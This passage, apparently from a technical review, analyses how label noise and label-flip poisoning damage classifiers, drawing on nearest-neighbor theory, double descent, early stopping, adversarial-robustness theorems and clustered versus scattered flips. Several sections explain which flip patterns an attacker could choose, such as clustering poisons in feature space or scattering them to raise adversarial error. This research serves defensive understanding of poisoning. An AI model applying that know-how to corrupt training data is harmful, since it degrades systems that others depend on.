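In their classification experiments, they flip only training labels and measure error on correctly labeled test data. Since no experiment can use infinite training data, they plot the error against the noise level p for larger and larger training sets and see where the curves settle. A benign method's curve sinks toward the lowest possible error at moderate noise levels, while a tempered method's curve stays above that error and rises with p.

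In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each wrong label replaced a correct one, so extra error could come from the wrong labels or from having fewer correct ones. A noise profile also helps separate these causes. As the training set grows at a fixed flip rate, the number of correct labels grows too, so a shortage of them matters less and less. Any extra error that remains must come from how the method handles the wrong labels.

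### The nearest-neighbor case

One-nearest-neighbor classification is a simple case of tempered overfitting. Suppose random noise flips each training label with probability p. If the training set is so large that a test point and its nearest training example almost always share the same true class, the error on clean test data is about p.

In a smaller training set, the closest example sometimes belongs to the wrong class. Let e be the classifier's error without any flips. With two classes, a flip turns a correct answer into a wrong one and a wrong answer into a correct one, so the error becomes

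e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p = e + p(1 − 2e).

If e is 2% and p is 10%, the error is 11.6%.

All four claims of the buffer argument hold for this classifier. It fits every wrong label, each one changes predictions only for the inputs closest to it, those inputs make up 1/n of the test data on average, and the flipped labels don't reinforce one another. But pn flipped labels still cause errors on pn × 1/n = p of the test inputs. The total damage can therefore be as large as the poison fraction, even though the local fit limits the damage from each poisoned example. If an attacker relabels 30 of 1,000 photographs, the error rate can rise by 3 percentage points.

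Voting among neighbors reduces the loss. Suppose that 10% of labels are flipped and a classifier takes the majority label of the three nearest examples, all of which belong to the correct class. It is wrong only if at least two of the three labels are flipped, which happens 2.8% of the time. With five neighbors, the figure is 0.9%. More data does not reduce these figures, so overfitting remains tempered for any fixed number of neighbors. It becomes benign if the number of neighbors grows with the logarithm of the number of training examples, but the classifier then no longer reproduces most of the wrong labels.

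### Networks trained until they fit the noise

Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels per layer, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, leaving out frogs and horses so that each class contained four kinds of image. They flipped up to half of the training labels at random and trained without weight decay or dropout until the network fitted them.

Error on clean test images rose with the flip rate. As the training sets grew, the curves approached a line with a slope of about one, as they would for one-nearest-neighbor, so flipping 10% of the labels adds about 10 percentage points of error. A classifier that followed the majority label among similar training images would avoid nearly all of those errors, because 90% of the labels are still correct.

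The same pattern appeared with all ten CIFAR-10 classes and, in a single run, with an older type of convolutional network on a larger image collection. It even appeared on a task where the inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions and the correct answer was always +1. A three-layer network trained to fit this data with a small share of the labels flipped still predicted −1 at some new points, with training sets of up to 360,000 examples.

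For kernel regression, Mallinar and colleagues also derived what separates the three outcomes. The eigenvalues of a kernel measure how strongly it responds to different patterns in the data, and the result depends on how quickly they shrink. If the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−α) with α > 1, and the labels contain noise of variance σ², the squared error of a model that fits every label approaches

α × σ².

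The lowest possible error is σ², so fitting the noise adds (α − 1)σ². Overfitting is catastrophic if the eigenvalues shrink faster than any power of 1/i. It is benign if they shrink only slightly faster than 1/i, which is also Bartlett and colleagues' condition for infinitely many dimensions. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations matched it closely.

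Infinitely wide ReLU networks have α = (d + 1)/d for d-dimensional data when they behave like kernel methods. Fitting the noise therefore adds about σ²/d to the test error, which is a tenth of the noise variance for ten-dimensional data. This effect is much smaller than the slope of one in the classification experiments, and Mallinar and colleagues don't explain the difference. They keep the task fixed and add data, while work that finds benign overfitting usually increases the number of dimensions along with the number of examples.

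These categories describe behavior in the limit of infinite training data, and a real training set may be far from that limit. Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel is catastrophic in theory, but its noise profile looked tempered on MNIST's 60,000 images. With data on a 1,000-dimensional sphere, it showed no catastrophic behavior even with a million examples. Mallinar and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized datasets, and they note that networks might overfit benignly on some other tasks.

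### Test errors that copy the training errors

The slope of one suggests that a network reproduces the error rate of its training labels as well as the labels themselves. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested this by adding label noise to only one kind of image. They labeled CIFAR-10 images only as animals or objects, without marking which animals were cats, then changed the label of each cat to "object" with probability 30%. Cats are a tenth of the images, so 3% of all labels were wrong. A Wide ResNet that fitted every training label classified roughly 30% of test cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected.

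In another test, Nakkiran and Bansal relabeled one CIFAR-10 class as another at rates from 0 to 100%. At every rate, the network gave the new label to roughly the same share of the class's test images as had been relabeled in training. An ideal classifier would have ignored the wrong labels until they made up half of the class, then switched entirely to the new label. When they relabeled 30% of each class as a second class and 20% as a third, the network's test errors had similar proportions.

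They propose a general rule for networks and other methods that fit all their training labels. Let L divide the inputs into groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and suppose that the same training method could learn to recognize these groups with an error of at most ε. If y is a training label and f(x) the model's prediction for a new input, then the pairs

(L(x), f(x)) and (L(x), y)

should have nearly the same distribution, with no event differing in probability by more than about ε. Within each group that the method can recognize, wrong predictions should be about as common as wrong labels.

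Nakkiran and Bansal prove this rule for one-nearest-neighbor under a mild condition. If the training example closest to a test input belongs to the same group as the input except with probability ε, and its distribution differs from that of a random input by at most δ, then the copied labels have the same proportions as the training labels, to within ε + δ. For networks, the rule is a conjecture supported by experiments. Nakkiran and Bansal have not worked out exactly which networks and datasets it applies to.

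A fully connected network, which could not reliably tell cats from other animals, did not limit its errors to cats. This exception supports their explanation and suggests that an attacker who wants errors in a particular group needs a network that can recognize that group. The experiment used random noise within a class, but it also shows that an overall drop of 3 percentage points can hide a drop of about 30 points for cats.

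Ensembles also depart from the rule, because a vote among several models follows the most common label instead of reproducing the error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 kernel classifiers on random samples of 5,000 MNIST digits, relabeling zeros as ones with probability 40% and drawing new label noise for each classifier. About 40% of the classifiers labeled a typical test zero as a one, so a majority vote would have been correct. Models trained on the same poisoned data all get the same wrong labels, so their errors might coincide more often. But in some of Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, networks shared a training set and differed only in their random starting weights, and their predictions still varied enough for voting to have a similar effect.

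### Larger networks

Wrong labels do the most damage when a model has barely enough capacity to fit them. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 5 to 20% random wrong labels. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which the networks could just fit the training set, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. Without the added wrong labels, test error plateaued instead of peaking.

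Linear regression shows why the peak occurs. Suppose there are n = 1,000 training examples, with label noise of variance σ² and independent Gaussian features of equal variance. With q features, the noise adds an expected error of σ² × q/(n − q − 1) to an ordinary least-squares fit when q is well below n, and σ² × n/(q − n − 1) to the smallest-norm fit when q is well above n.

| Features | Error added by the noise, as a multiple of σ² |
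|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,010 | 111 |
| 1,100 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

With about 1,000 features, essentially only one set of weights fits all the labels. Those weights must be extreme to fit the noise, and they affect predictions everywhere. With 10,000 features, many sets of weights fit, and the set with the smallest weights barely changes other predictions. The table excludes errors in learning the true relationship, which can grow as features are added.

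Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in deep networks. When a network can only just fit the data, fitting even slightly wrong labels damages its overall structure, while a larger network has room to absorb them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that larger models in the second descent fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible, and in this sense may be simpler despite having more parameters.

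Adding wrong labels also moves the peak toward larger networks, because there is more to memorize. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) likewise found that label noise raised test error and shifted the peak to larger models, although the largest models still performed best. In principle, poisoning could push a network that had just enough spare capacity back into the vulnerable range. More clean data might not help such a network. In tests with 20% noise, more training examples did little for networks close to the peak, although they helped smaller and larger ones.

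Modern training practices often avoid the double descent peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent is not expected with practices such as early stopping and generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size.

Larger networks therefore avoid the especially large losses near the peak, but wrong labels still increase their error. The Wide ResNets of Mallinar and colleagues approached a slope of one despite their ample capacity. Widening a network does not add new variation to the images, unlike adding independent features in linear regression. In their theory, even infinitely wide ReLU networks retain some of the error caused by fitting noise.

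### Longer training

Stopping training before a network fits the wrong labels avoids much of the error they cause. Mallinar and colleagues tested this on photographs of house numbers, training Wide ResNets to distinguish zeros from ones with some labels flipped. With more training data, the error of networks stopped early by cross-validation approached zero even at sizable noise levels. The error of networks trained until they fitted the noise instead approached a level that rose roughly linearly with the share of flipped labels. On MNIST, a fully connected network trained for a single pass came close to benign behavior, but the same network trained to fit every label did not.

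In a simpler test, the correct output was always 1, and the network was trained on labels with random noise of variance 1. Its test error soon fell almost to the lowest possible value. Test error began to rise once training error dropped below the noise variance, because the network could then improve its fit only by matching the noise. It then leveled off at a higher value, which barely depended on the size of the training set.

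Nakkiran and Bansal saw the same pattern in networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 labels. At each stage of training, the mistakes on test images closely resembled the predictions on training images. As a network reproduced more of the wrong training labels, it made more of the same mistakes on new images. Regularizing a kernel method more strongly had a similar effect to stopping training early, because it kept the model from fitting the noise.

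Very long training can undo some of the harm in a large network. Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error in large networks often fell, rose as the networks began to fit the noise, and then fell again. In some runs with 10% noise, the final error was lower than the early minimum. In medium-sized networks that could only just fit the data, the error rose and did not fall again, so stopping early was better. Baygorrea and Gomes saw no such recovery in their MNIST networks within 200 passes.

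Like other limits on memorization, early stopping may also cost accuracy on rare subpopulations, which tests on zeros and ones are unlikely to reveal.

### When the loss becomes noticeable

Dividing the loss of accuracy by the share of wrong labels gives a ratio that can be compared across very different experiments. A ratio of 1 means that accuracy falls by one percentage point for each percentage point of wrong labels.

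| Experiment | Wrong labels | Accuracy lost, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, simple label-flip attack | 3% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Baygorrea and Gomes, MNIST, best point in training | 20% | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| Wyner and colleagues, AdaBoost on vowels | 2.6% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Baygorrea and Gomes, MNIST, after 200 passes | 20% | 13.0 | 0.65 |
| Baygorrea and Gomes, MNIST, after 200 passes | 40% | 32.6 | 0.8 |
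| Nakkiran and Bansal, mislabeled cats | 3% | about 3 | about 1 |

The ratio is lowest for Lu and colleagues' attack and for the MNIST network at its best point, when it had fitted few of its wrong labels. If Lu and colleagues' network also left many of its wrong labels unfitted, its small loss is evidence that ordinary training can resist a few label flips, but not that memorizing them is harmless.

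Accuracy measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points when the true figure is near 95%. With a ratio of 1, a poison fraction of 1% would therefore cause a clearly measurable loss of one point. With a ratio of 0.07, it would take a poison fraction of about 15% to cause the same loss. In either case, a developer with no clean model for comparison might overlook a loss of several points.

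Except for the test with cats, these figures apply to wrong labels spread more or less at random, and most come from small image datasets. At the 3% rate typical of poisoning experiments, such labels would probably reduce accuracy by between a fraction of a point and about 3 points. Koh and colleagues caused much larger losses, of 17 to 21 points, in linear classifiers with the same percentage of optimized poisons.

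### Wrong labels in a prompt

Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt without changing their parameters (in-context learning). Wrong labels in the prompt affect only the answers to that prompt, but the same question arises about whether a model can reproduce them and still answer new queries correctly.

Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, studied this in a student project with a simplified linear model of a transformer. Each prompt contained examples from two clusters of random points, centered at μ and −μ, with labels +1 and −1. The model multiplied each example by its label and averaged the results to get an estimate m of μ. It then classified a query x by the sign of

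m · Wx,

where W is a matrix learned from many such tasks. Flipping a label reverses one example's contribution to the average, so a few flips shorten the estimate without changing its general direction.

In some tests, 20% of the labels were flipped, both for the 20 examples in the prompt and for the queries, so even a perfect classifier would match only 80% of the query labels. With 1,500 features and well-separated clusters, the model reached this 80% while also matching 99% of the labels in the prompt. With the clusters much closer together, it did no better than guessing. With 30% of labels flipped and the clusters well separated, it matched 63% of the query labels, which corresponds to about 82% accuracy on the true labels.

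The project also reports perfect accuracy on clean queries when 40% of the labels in the prompt were wrong, but this cannot be right if each label was flipped independently. In about 13% of prompts with 20 examples, more than half of the labels would then be wrong, and the prompt would point to the opposite answer. Even the best possible method would average only about 81% accuracy. The validation prompts may not have contained the flipped labels.

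The credible results suggest that scattered wrong labels in a prompt do little harm when the classes are well separated and the correct labels have a clear majority. Chandrupatla and colleagues tested label noise only in the simplified model, so this result may not hold for full transformers. An attacker who can write part of a prompt could also choose which examples to mislabel.

### Damage that clean test accuracy misses

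Memorizing wrong labels can make a model more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them, even if its accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't fall. For a model f and a maximum change γ, the adversarial error is the probability that a random input x with correct label y has some z within distance γ for which f(z) ≠ y. A training point whose wrong label the model has memorized can serve as z for every input within γ of it.

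Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that a finite number B of balls, each of radius ρ, together contain at least a share c₁ of all inputs. Each ball must contain at least a share c₂/B, and all the inputs in a ball must have the same correct label. Each training label is flipped independently with probability η. If the number of training examples m satisfies

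m ≥ (B / (η c₂)) × log(B/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ for changes of up to 2ρ.

The proof shows that every ball probably contains a mislabeled training example. The probability that a given ball contains none is at most (1 − ηc₂/B)ᵐ, which is no more than δ/B for the required m. Summing over all B balls, the probability that at least one ball contains none is at most δ. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so someone can move any input in the ball to the mislabeled example, a distance of at most 2ρ, and get the wrong answer.

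For example, suppose 100 equally likely balls contain all the inputs, 1% of labels are wrong and δ is 5%. The theorem then requires about 76,000 training examples, of which about 760 are mislabeled. If 10% of labels are wrong, it requires 7,600 examples, again with about 760 mislabeled. An attacker who could choose which labels to flip would need to flip only 100, one in each ball.

The theorem applies even to a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabeled training points. When inputs vary continuously, such a classifier has no error on new test data, because a test input almost never coincides with a training point. But with enough mislabeled points, nearly every input could be close to one, so a small change to the input could cause an error. Very narrow spikes, the best case for the buffer argument, therefore preserve accuracy only on ordinary inputs.

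Sanyal and colleagues tested this first on an artificial task built from one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the two images, flipped some of the labels and trained a small network. When the images varied little, the network could not memorize the flipped labels, and its ordinary test error and adversarial error both stayed low. With more variation, it fitted every label, and at some levels of label noise its adversarial error rose sharply while its ordinary test error stayed close to zero. In the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabeled training examples of the opposite class. Adversarial examples were far fewer early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

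Sanyal and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the full MNIST dataset after giving a share of the training images random labels. Adversarial error again rose much faster than ordinary test error as that share increased. These experiments used random noise, but the researchers warn that an attacker could add wrong labels to raise adversarial error without lowering test accuracy.

They also studied adversarial training, which trains a network on slightly altered inputs to make it resist such changes. They found that ordinary training fitted some labeling mistakes already in MNIST and CIFAR-10 that adversarial training did not. When they randomized 15% of MNIST's training labels, an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had randomized labels. But the randomization would have made about 8,100 of the 60,000 labels wrong, so the network apparently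 still fitted some 7,000 wrong labels.

Resisting memorization in this way reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 classified 95.25% of test images correctly after ordinary training, 92.77% after adversarial training with small changes and 81.62% with larger ones. The training images that an adversarially trained network got wrong tended to have high memorization scores, as calculated by Feldman and Zhang. Some were valid but unusual, and the network also misclassified test images that looked like them. As Feldman's theory predicts, the network failed to memorize useful rare examples as well as wrong labels.

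Sanyal and colleagues do not claim that wrong labels are the only cause of adversarial examples. Removing them was not enough to make networks robust, and networks trained on clean synthetic data also had decision boundaries that passed too close to many inputs.

A later theorem removes the assumptions about equally filled balls with a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, consider any bounded, closed region C that contains a share μ(C) of the inputs. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover C. If

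m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) η)) × log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4 for changes of up to ρ. The guarantee covers a smaller share of inputs than the earlier one, but it holds for every distribution of inputs.

The required number of examples can be enormous. Covering all possible MNIST images for changes of up to 0.2 per pixel takes about 10⁷⁸⁴ balls, yet experiments show the effect with 50,000 images. Far fewer examples are needed if many inputs lie close together. For instance, if a share r of the inputs falls in a single small ball, on the order of 1/η examples are enough to guarantee an adversarial error of r/4.

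Paleka and Sanyal also prove that no theorem covering all classifiers and distributions could be much stronger. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, they construct classifiers that fit an exponentially large number of noisy labels and have almost no adversarial error. The training points are so far apart that a narrow spike around each one affects very few inputs. Real networks are much more vulnerable, which Paleka and Sanyal attribute partly to the kinds of functions networks tend to learn. In earlier CIFAR-10 experiments they cite, adversarial error was about 80% with 10% label noise and input changes of only 0.004.

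They also prove that uniform random noise causes nearly as much adversarial error as the worst choice of flipped labels, given slightly more data and slightly larger changes to the inputs. The example with 100 balls suggests why. Random flips are inefficient, but a moderate number will still reach every ball. In their experiments, mistakes by human annotators harmed robustness less than the same amount of uniform noise. This may be because people tend to mislabel similar, confusing images, which leaves other regions free of wrong labels. An attacker seeking this kind of damage may do better to scatter poisons than to cluster them, because more inputs will then be close to a poison.

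## Why clustered wrong labels defeat the local majority

Scattering wrong labels is usually a poor way to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, though it may be the best way to put a wrong label near every input. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) explain this in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* by comparing convolutional networks with a K-nearest-neighbor classifier, which predicts the most common label among the K training examples closest to an input. Wrong labels change that prediction only if one of them becomes the most common label in the neighborhood, which happens easily when the errors are clustered but rarely when they are scattered.

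### Network outputs and local labels

Drory and colleagues trained networks with several kinds of label noise and found that the networks' class probabilities tended to match the mix of labels among similar training examples. In their uniform noise, a share γ of the examples receive a label drawn at random from all L classes, including the correct one. In a typical neighborhood, the correct label therefore has a share of 1 − γ + γ/L, and every other label has γ/L. For 30% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, those shares are 73% and 3%, and the network's outputs for test images were usually close to them. When the noise could change each class to only one wrong label, the network split most of the probability between the correct label and that one.

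The usual training loss encourages this. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, point out that label noise shifts a flexible model toward the distribution of the noisy labels. In the earlier example of 100 similar dogs, ten of them labeled "cat", the balance point was a 90% probability for "dog", which equals the local share of correct labels. The model still predicts "dog" because that label has the highest probability.

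Drory and colleagues also compared outputs with neighborhoods in a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean labels. For each test image, they counted the labels of its nearest neighbors in the network's next-to-last layer. The counts closely resembled the output probabilities (median chi-square distance 0.14). But they chose the best-fitting number of neighbors for each image, from 10 to 300, so the test does not show that any single neighborhood size describes the network.

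### How often scattered flips win the vote

Suppose each of the K neighbors independently carries label j with probability q_j. The probability that the correct label wins is

Q = Σ [K! / (n₁! n₂! … n_L!)] × q₁^n₁ × q₂^n₂ × … × q_L^n_L,

where n_j is the number of neighbors with label j. The sum covers every combination in which the correct label has more neighbors than any other. The probabilities are

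q_j = (1 − γ) C_j + γ Σₖ P(j|k) Cₖ.

C_j is the share of label j in the neighborhood before noise is added, and P(j|k) is the probability that a corrupted example of class k receives label j. A neighbor can have label j either because it kept that label or because the noise assigned it.

The formula becomes simpler if all the neighbors belong to the correct class and every corrupted label flips to the same wrong class. For odd K,

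Q = Σ [K! / (n! (K − n)!)] × (1 − γ)ⁿ × γ^(K − n), with n running from (K + 1)/2 to K.

With 15 neighbors, the wrong label wins if at least eight of them carry it. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a neighborhood contains three flipped labels on average, and only about 0.4% of neighborhoods contain eight or more. If 40% are flipped, the average is six, and the wrong label wins in about 21% of neighborhoods. The table gives the error for different neighborhood sizes and for concentrated flips.

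| Labels flipped | K = 1, scattered | K = 15, scattered | K = 101, scattered | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.003% | almost 0 | about 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.4% | almost 0 | about 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 5% | below 0.01% | about 30% |
| 40% | 40% | 21% | 2% | about 40% |

Wrong labels do even less harm when they are split among several classes. If 40% of the labels are wrong but spread evenly over nine other classes, a wrong label wins the vote among 15 neighbors only about 0.5% of the time.

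Scattered flips cost more where the classes overlap. Take two classes and a neighborhood that is 60% dogs and 40% cats before any noise. Flipping 20% of the labels at random makes the split 56 to 44, which raises the formula's error for dogs from 21% to 32%. (The error is above zero without noise because Drory and colleagues treat the clean labels as random draws too, an approximation that simplifies the calculation.)

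### Flips gathered in one place

Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle "cat". A test poodle's nearest neighbors are mostly other poodles, so nearly all of them carry the wrong label. The neighborhoods of other dogs contain almost no wrong labels. Accuracy therefore equals the share of test inputs that fall in clean regions, which is about

1 − γ

if test inputs are spread evenly. Concentrating 20% of flips in this way loses about 20% of test inputs, nearly 50 times as many as scattering them does with 15 neighbors. A larger K does not help until the neighborhoods outgrow the mislabeled cluster.

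The attacker who relabels 30 of 1,000 cat and dog photographs can likewise scatter the wrong labels or cluster them. If half the photographs show dogs and the attacker relabels 30 of these at random, the chance that at least eight of a dog's 15 neighbors are mislabeled is below one in a million. If the 30 photographs are instead all the poodles in the training set, the classifier will call nearly every test poodle a cat. Overall accuracy falls by about 3 percentage points if poodles are as common in the test data as in the training set.

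To test the prediction, Drory and colleagues trained a network on correct labels and used its next-to-last layer to divide each class into clusters of similar images. They then gave every image in one cluster of each class the same wrong label. An attacker who controls the labels could do the same, although the researchers did not optimize the errors to do damage. With 20% of MNIST labels wrong, a convolutional network classified about 100% of test digits correctly when the errors were scattered and about 80% when they were concentrated. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they varied the concentrated noise from about 10% to 50% by changing the number of clusters, and the networks failed to resist it, as predicted.

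For scattered noise, the formula closely matched the accuracy of real nearest-neighbor classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It matched networks less exactly but captured the general shape of their results. When the noise flipped labels in each class to one other class, accuracy stayed high until nearly half the labels were wrong, and then the networks learned the wrong labels. Under uniform noise, accuracy didn't drop noticeably until the noise approached 90%. The formula does not determine which K a network corresponds to, so Drory and colleagues compared each network with curves for several values. The formula is therefore better at explaining why accuracy stays high and then collapses than at predicting a network's accuracy in advance. They did not test concentrated noise on ImageNet.

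Relabeling a whole cluster also flips more labels than necessary, because the wrong label only has to outnumber the correct one. If the correct label has a share a of the examples at some location and its strongest rival has a share b, an attacker must flip slightly more than (a − b)/2 of the labels there to change the prediction. The change lowers accuracy at that location by a − b. For a classifier that follows the exact local majority everywhere, each percentage point of flipped labels can therefore lower accuracy by at most two points, wherever the attacker puts them. At a poison fraction of 3%, the limit is 6 points, well below the losses that Koh and colleagues caused in linear classifiers.

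With a finite number of neighbors, the limit is not strict, because some training examples are close neighbors of unusually many inputs. Drory and colleagues cite work by Tomašev and Buza in which such examples were more likely to be mislabeled. Nearest-neighbor classifiers were much less robust to that noise than to uniform noise.

### Tipping points

Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, study an ideal classifier that knows the exact mix of noisy labels at every input. This is like taking a vote among unlimited neighbors, so chance can no longer give a wrong label a local majority. Their uniform noise always changes the label, unlike that of Drory and colleagues. If it changes a share ε of the labels and spreads them evenly over the other c − 1 classes, an unambiguous input has a share 1 − ε of correct labels and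 ε/(c − 1) of each wrong one. These become equal at

ε = (c − 1)/c,

which Oyen and colleagues call the tipping point. It is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for 1,000. Below the tipping point, uniform noise has a property that *Label Noise: Ignorance is Bliss* calls immunity: a learner that ignores the noise and makes as few errors as possible on the noisy labels also makes as few as possible on the correct ones.

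If the wrong labels of each class go to only s other classes, in equal numbers, the tipping point is

ε = s/(s + 1),

regardless of how many classes there are in total. It falls from 83% for s = 5 to 67% for s = 2 and 50% for s = 1. When one wrong class is more common than the rest, it reaches a tie with the correct class sooner. This agrees with Rolnick and colleagues' test of structured noise on MNIST.

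Small networks followed the theory closely when trained on synthetic data, which consisted of two-dimensional clouds of points with up to ten classes and 100 training examples per class. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of an ordinary 32-layer residual network declined steadily instead of dropping suddenly as predicted. When the mislabeled examples in each class all received the same wrong label, accuracy was 78% at 20% noise, 59% at 40%, 35% at 60% and 15% at 80%. It fell by about 20 points with each 20-point increase in noise, as one would expect from a one-nearest-neighbor classifier. CleanLab, a method that removes suspicious examples before training, came much closer to the theory, with accuracy of 88% at 20% noise, 83% at 40% and only 22% at 60%.

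### Flips that create a new boundary

These tipping points come from noise in which every example of a class is equally likely to receive a wrong label. In feature-dependent (or instance-dependent) noise, that probability depends on the example itself. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) considers feature-dependent noise a better model of real annotation errors.

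Oyen and colleagues compared label flips near the boundaries between classes with flips far from them. Examples near a boundary are already ambiguous, so changing the prediction there lowers accuracy only slightly, and flips from the two sides partly cancel out. Flips far from the boundaries mislabel the most typical examples of a class. If enough of these examples are mislabeled, the wrong label gains a majority in the middle of the class, which creates a new decision boundary. On the synthetic data, flips far from the boundaries significantly lowered accuracy when only 10 or 20% of the labels were wrong, far below any tipping point for uniform or class-dependent noise.

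Which examples were flipped mattered more than which wrong label they received. When every example was equally likely to be flipped and only the new label depended on the example's position, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of class-dependent noise. Research on graph data is consistent with this. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) reports that a language model's errors repeatedly fell on examples that a classifier was already unsure about, and suggests that such errors may do less harm than noise with a more structured bias.

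The exact noise that Oyen and colleagues used is hard to reconstruct. For the harmful kind, which they call GapMax, their table of definitions gives the probability that an example x of class k keeps its label as

η_kk(x) ∝ max P(j|x) / P(k|x), taken over all classes j other than k,

and the probability that it changes to the likeliest wrong class as a constant ε. A reader who took η_kk for the probability of a flip would conclude that GapMax targets ambiguous examples. Since it is the probability of keeping the label, the definition agrees with their text: a typical example has a very low ratio and so rarely keeps its label. However, the two probabilities must add up to 1. They cannot do so if one varies with x and the other is constant. The table also gives no scaling that would make the average noise level ε. The abstract adds to the confusion by describing noise that "targets decision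 boundaries", although the most harmful flips lie far from the true ones.

On real images, feature-dependent noise had a much smaller effect. The table shows the ordinary residual network's test accuracy when images from each class could be mislabeled as only one other class.

| Dataset and noise level | Class-dependent noise | Feature-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 78.2% | 76.9% |
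| CIFAR-10, 40% | 58.9% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 57.4% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 42.2% | 37.2% |

Oyen and colleagues chose the images for these flips using a visual hash, a short code that is similar for images with similar shapes. They counted an image as typical if its code was near the average for its class. Images that are typical by this measure may not form tight groups in the features the network learns, so correct labels could still be the majority in most neighborhoods.

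### What counts as close

Similarity in learned features is a better measure of distance for this purpose. Photographs of poodles can differ in color, pose and background, so they may be far apart when compared pixel by pixel, but a network that has learned to recognize dogs will often place them close together. Poisons can therefore be neighbors in feature space even if they look randomly chosen to a person or to a filter that compares pixels. Drory and colleagues were able to use raw pixels for nearest-neighbor classification on MNIST, but used network features for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

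In the preprint of their paper, Oyen and colleagues also chose which labels to flip using the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They tested eight training methods designed for noisy labels, five of them versions of CleanLab. On CIFAR-100, with 20% feature-dependent noise and one possible wrong class, all eight were 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points less accurate with these flips than with flips determined by the visual hash. On CIFAR-10, there was no consistent difference. An attacker could also use a public network to choose flips, without access to the network that the developer will train.

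Defenses that compare examples with their neighbors are also vulnerable to clustered wrong labels. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a method that checks each training label against the labels of nearby examples in a network's feature space. The method's theoretical guarantee for finite training sets depends on how spread out the wrong labels are.

### Where the nearest-neighbor analogy breaks down

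Drory and colleagues stopped training early to limit memorization of wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) shows mathematically that a two-layer convolutional network can fit all the correctly labeled examples before it memorizes the mislabeled ones, the order Arpit and colleagues proposed. A vote among many neighbors describes the early stage much better than the later one.

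Mallinar and colleagues' results showed that a network that fits every wrong label behaves more like a classifier with K = 1. Scattered and clustered flips cause about the same total number of errors in such a classifier, so clustering mainly determines which inputs the network gets wrong, not how many. The large advantage of clustered poisons that Drory and colleagues measured thus applies to networks that resist scattered ones, for example because a developer stopped training early.

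Memorization also changes which examples are neighbors, as Feldman and Zhang's last-layer test suggested. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and measured the share of training images whose ten nearest neighbors mostly had a different label. With 39.4% of the labels wrong through human error, that share was 45.0% after two passes through the data and 9.0% after 40 passes, when the network reproduced nearly all the wrong labels. With 20.3% random errors, it fell from 22.3% to 8.8%. The features of mislabeled images had moved away from their true classes, so most of their neighbors shared their wrong labels.

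To tell whether poisoned examples were close enough together to form a local majority, a defender needs the features of a network that has not fitted them. This could be, for example, a network trained on clean data or one whose training was stopped early.

Bar, Drory and Giryes, in *A Spectral Perspective of DNN Robustness to Label Noise*, offer an explanation that does not involve neighbors. Ordinary training favors smooth functions, which suppress rapid variation, and scattered label noise is mostly rapid variation. When all the points in a large cluster share the same wrong label, the labels vary slowly except at the cluster's edge, so smoothing should leave most of the wrong labels intact. This explanation and the local-majority explanation make similar predictions, and the experiments of Drory and colleagues do not distinguish between them.

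### Structured errors in current models

Recent experiments support the idea that the pattern of wrong labels matters as well as their number, though most test milder patterns than a fully mislabeled cluster. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a language model with about 395 million parameters to choose among options, such as which department should handle a message. When trained on clean labels, the model was 86.9% accurate.

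| Wrong training labels | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| 10%, spread over all other options | 0.2 |
| 20%, spread over all other options | 3.4 |
| 40%, spread over all other options | 8.7 |
| 20%, all to one easily confused option | 7.4 |

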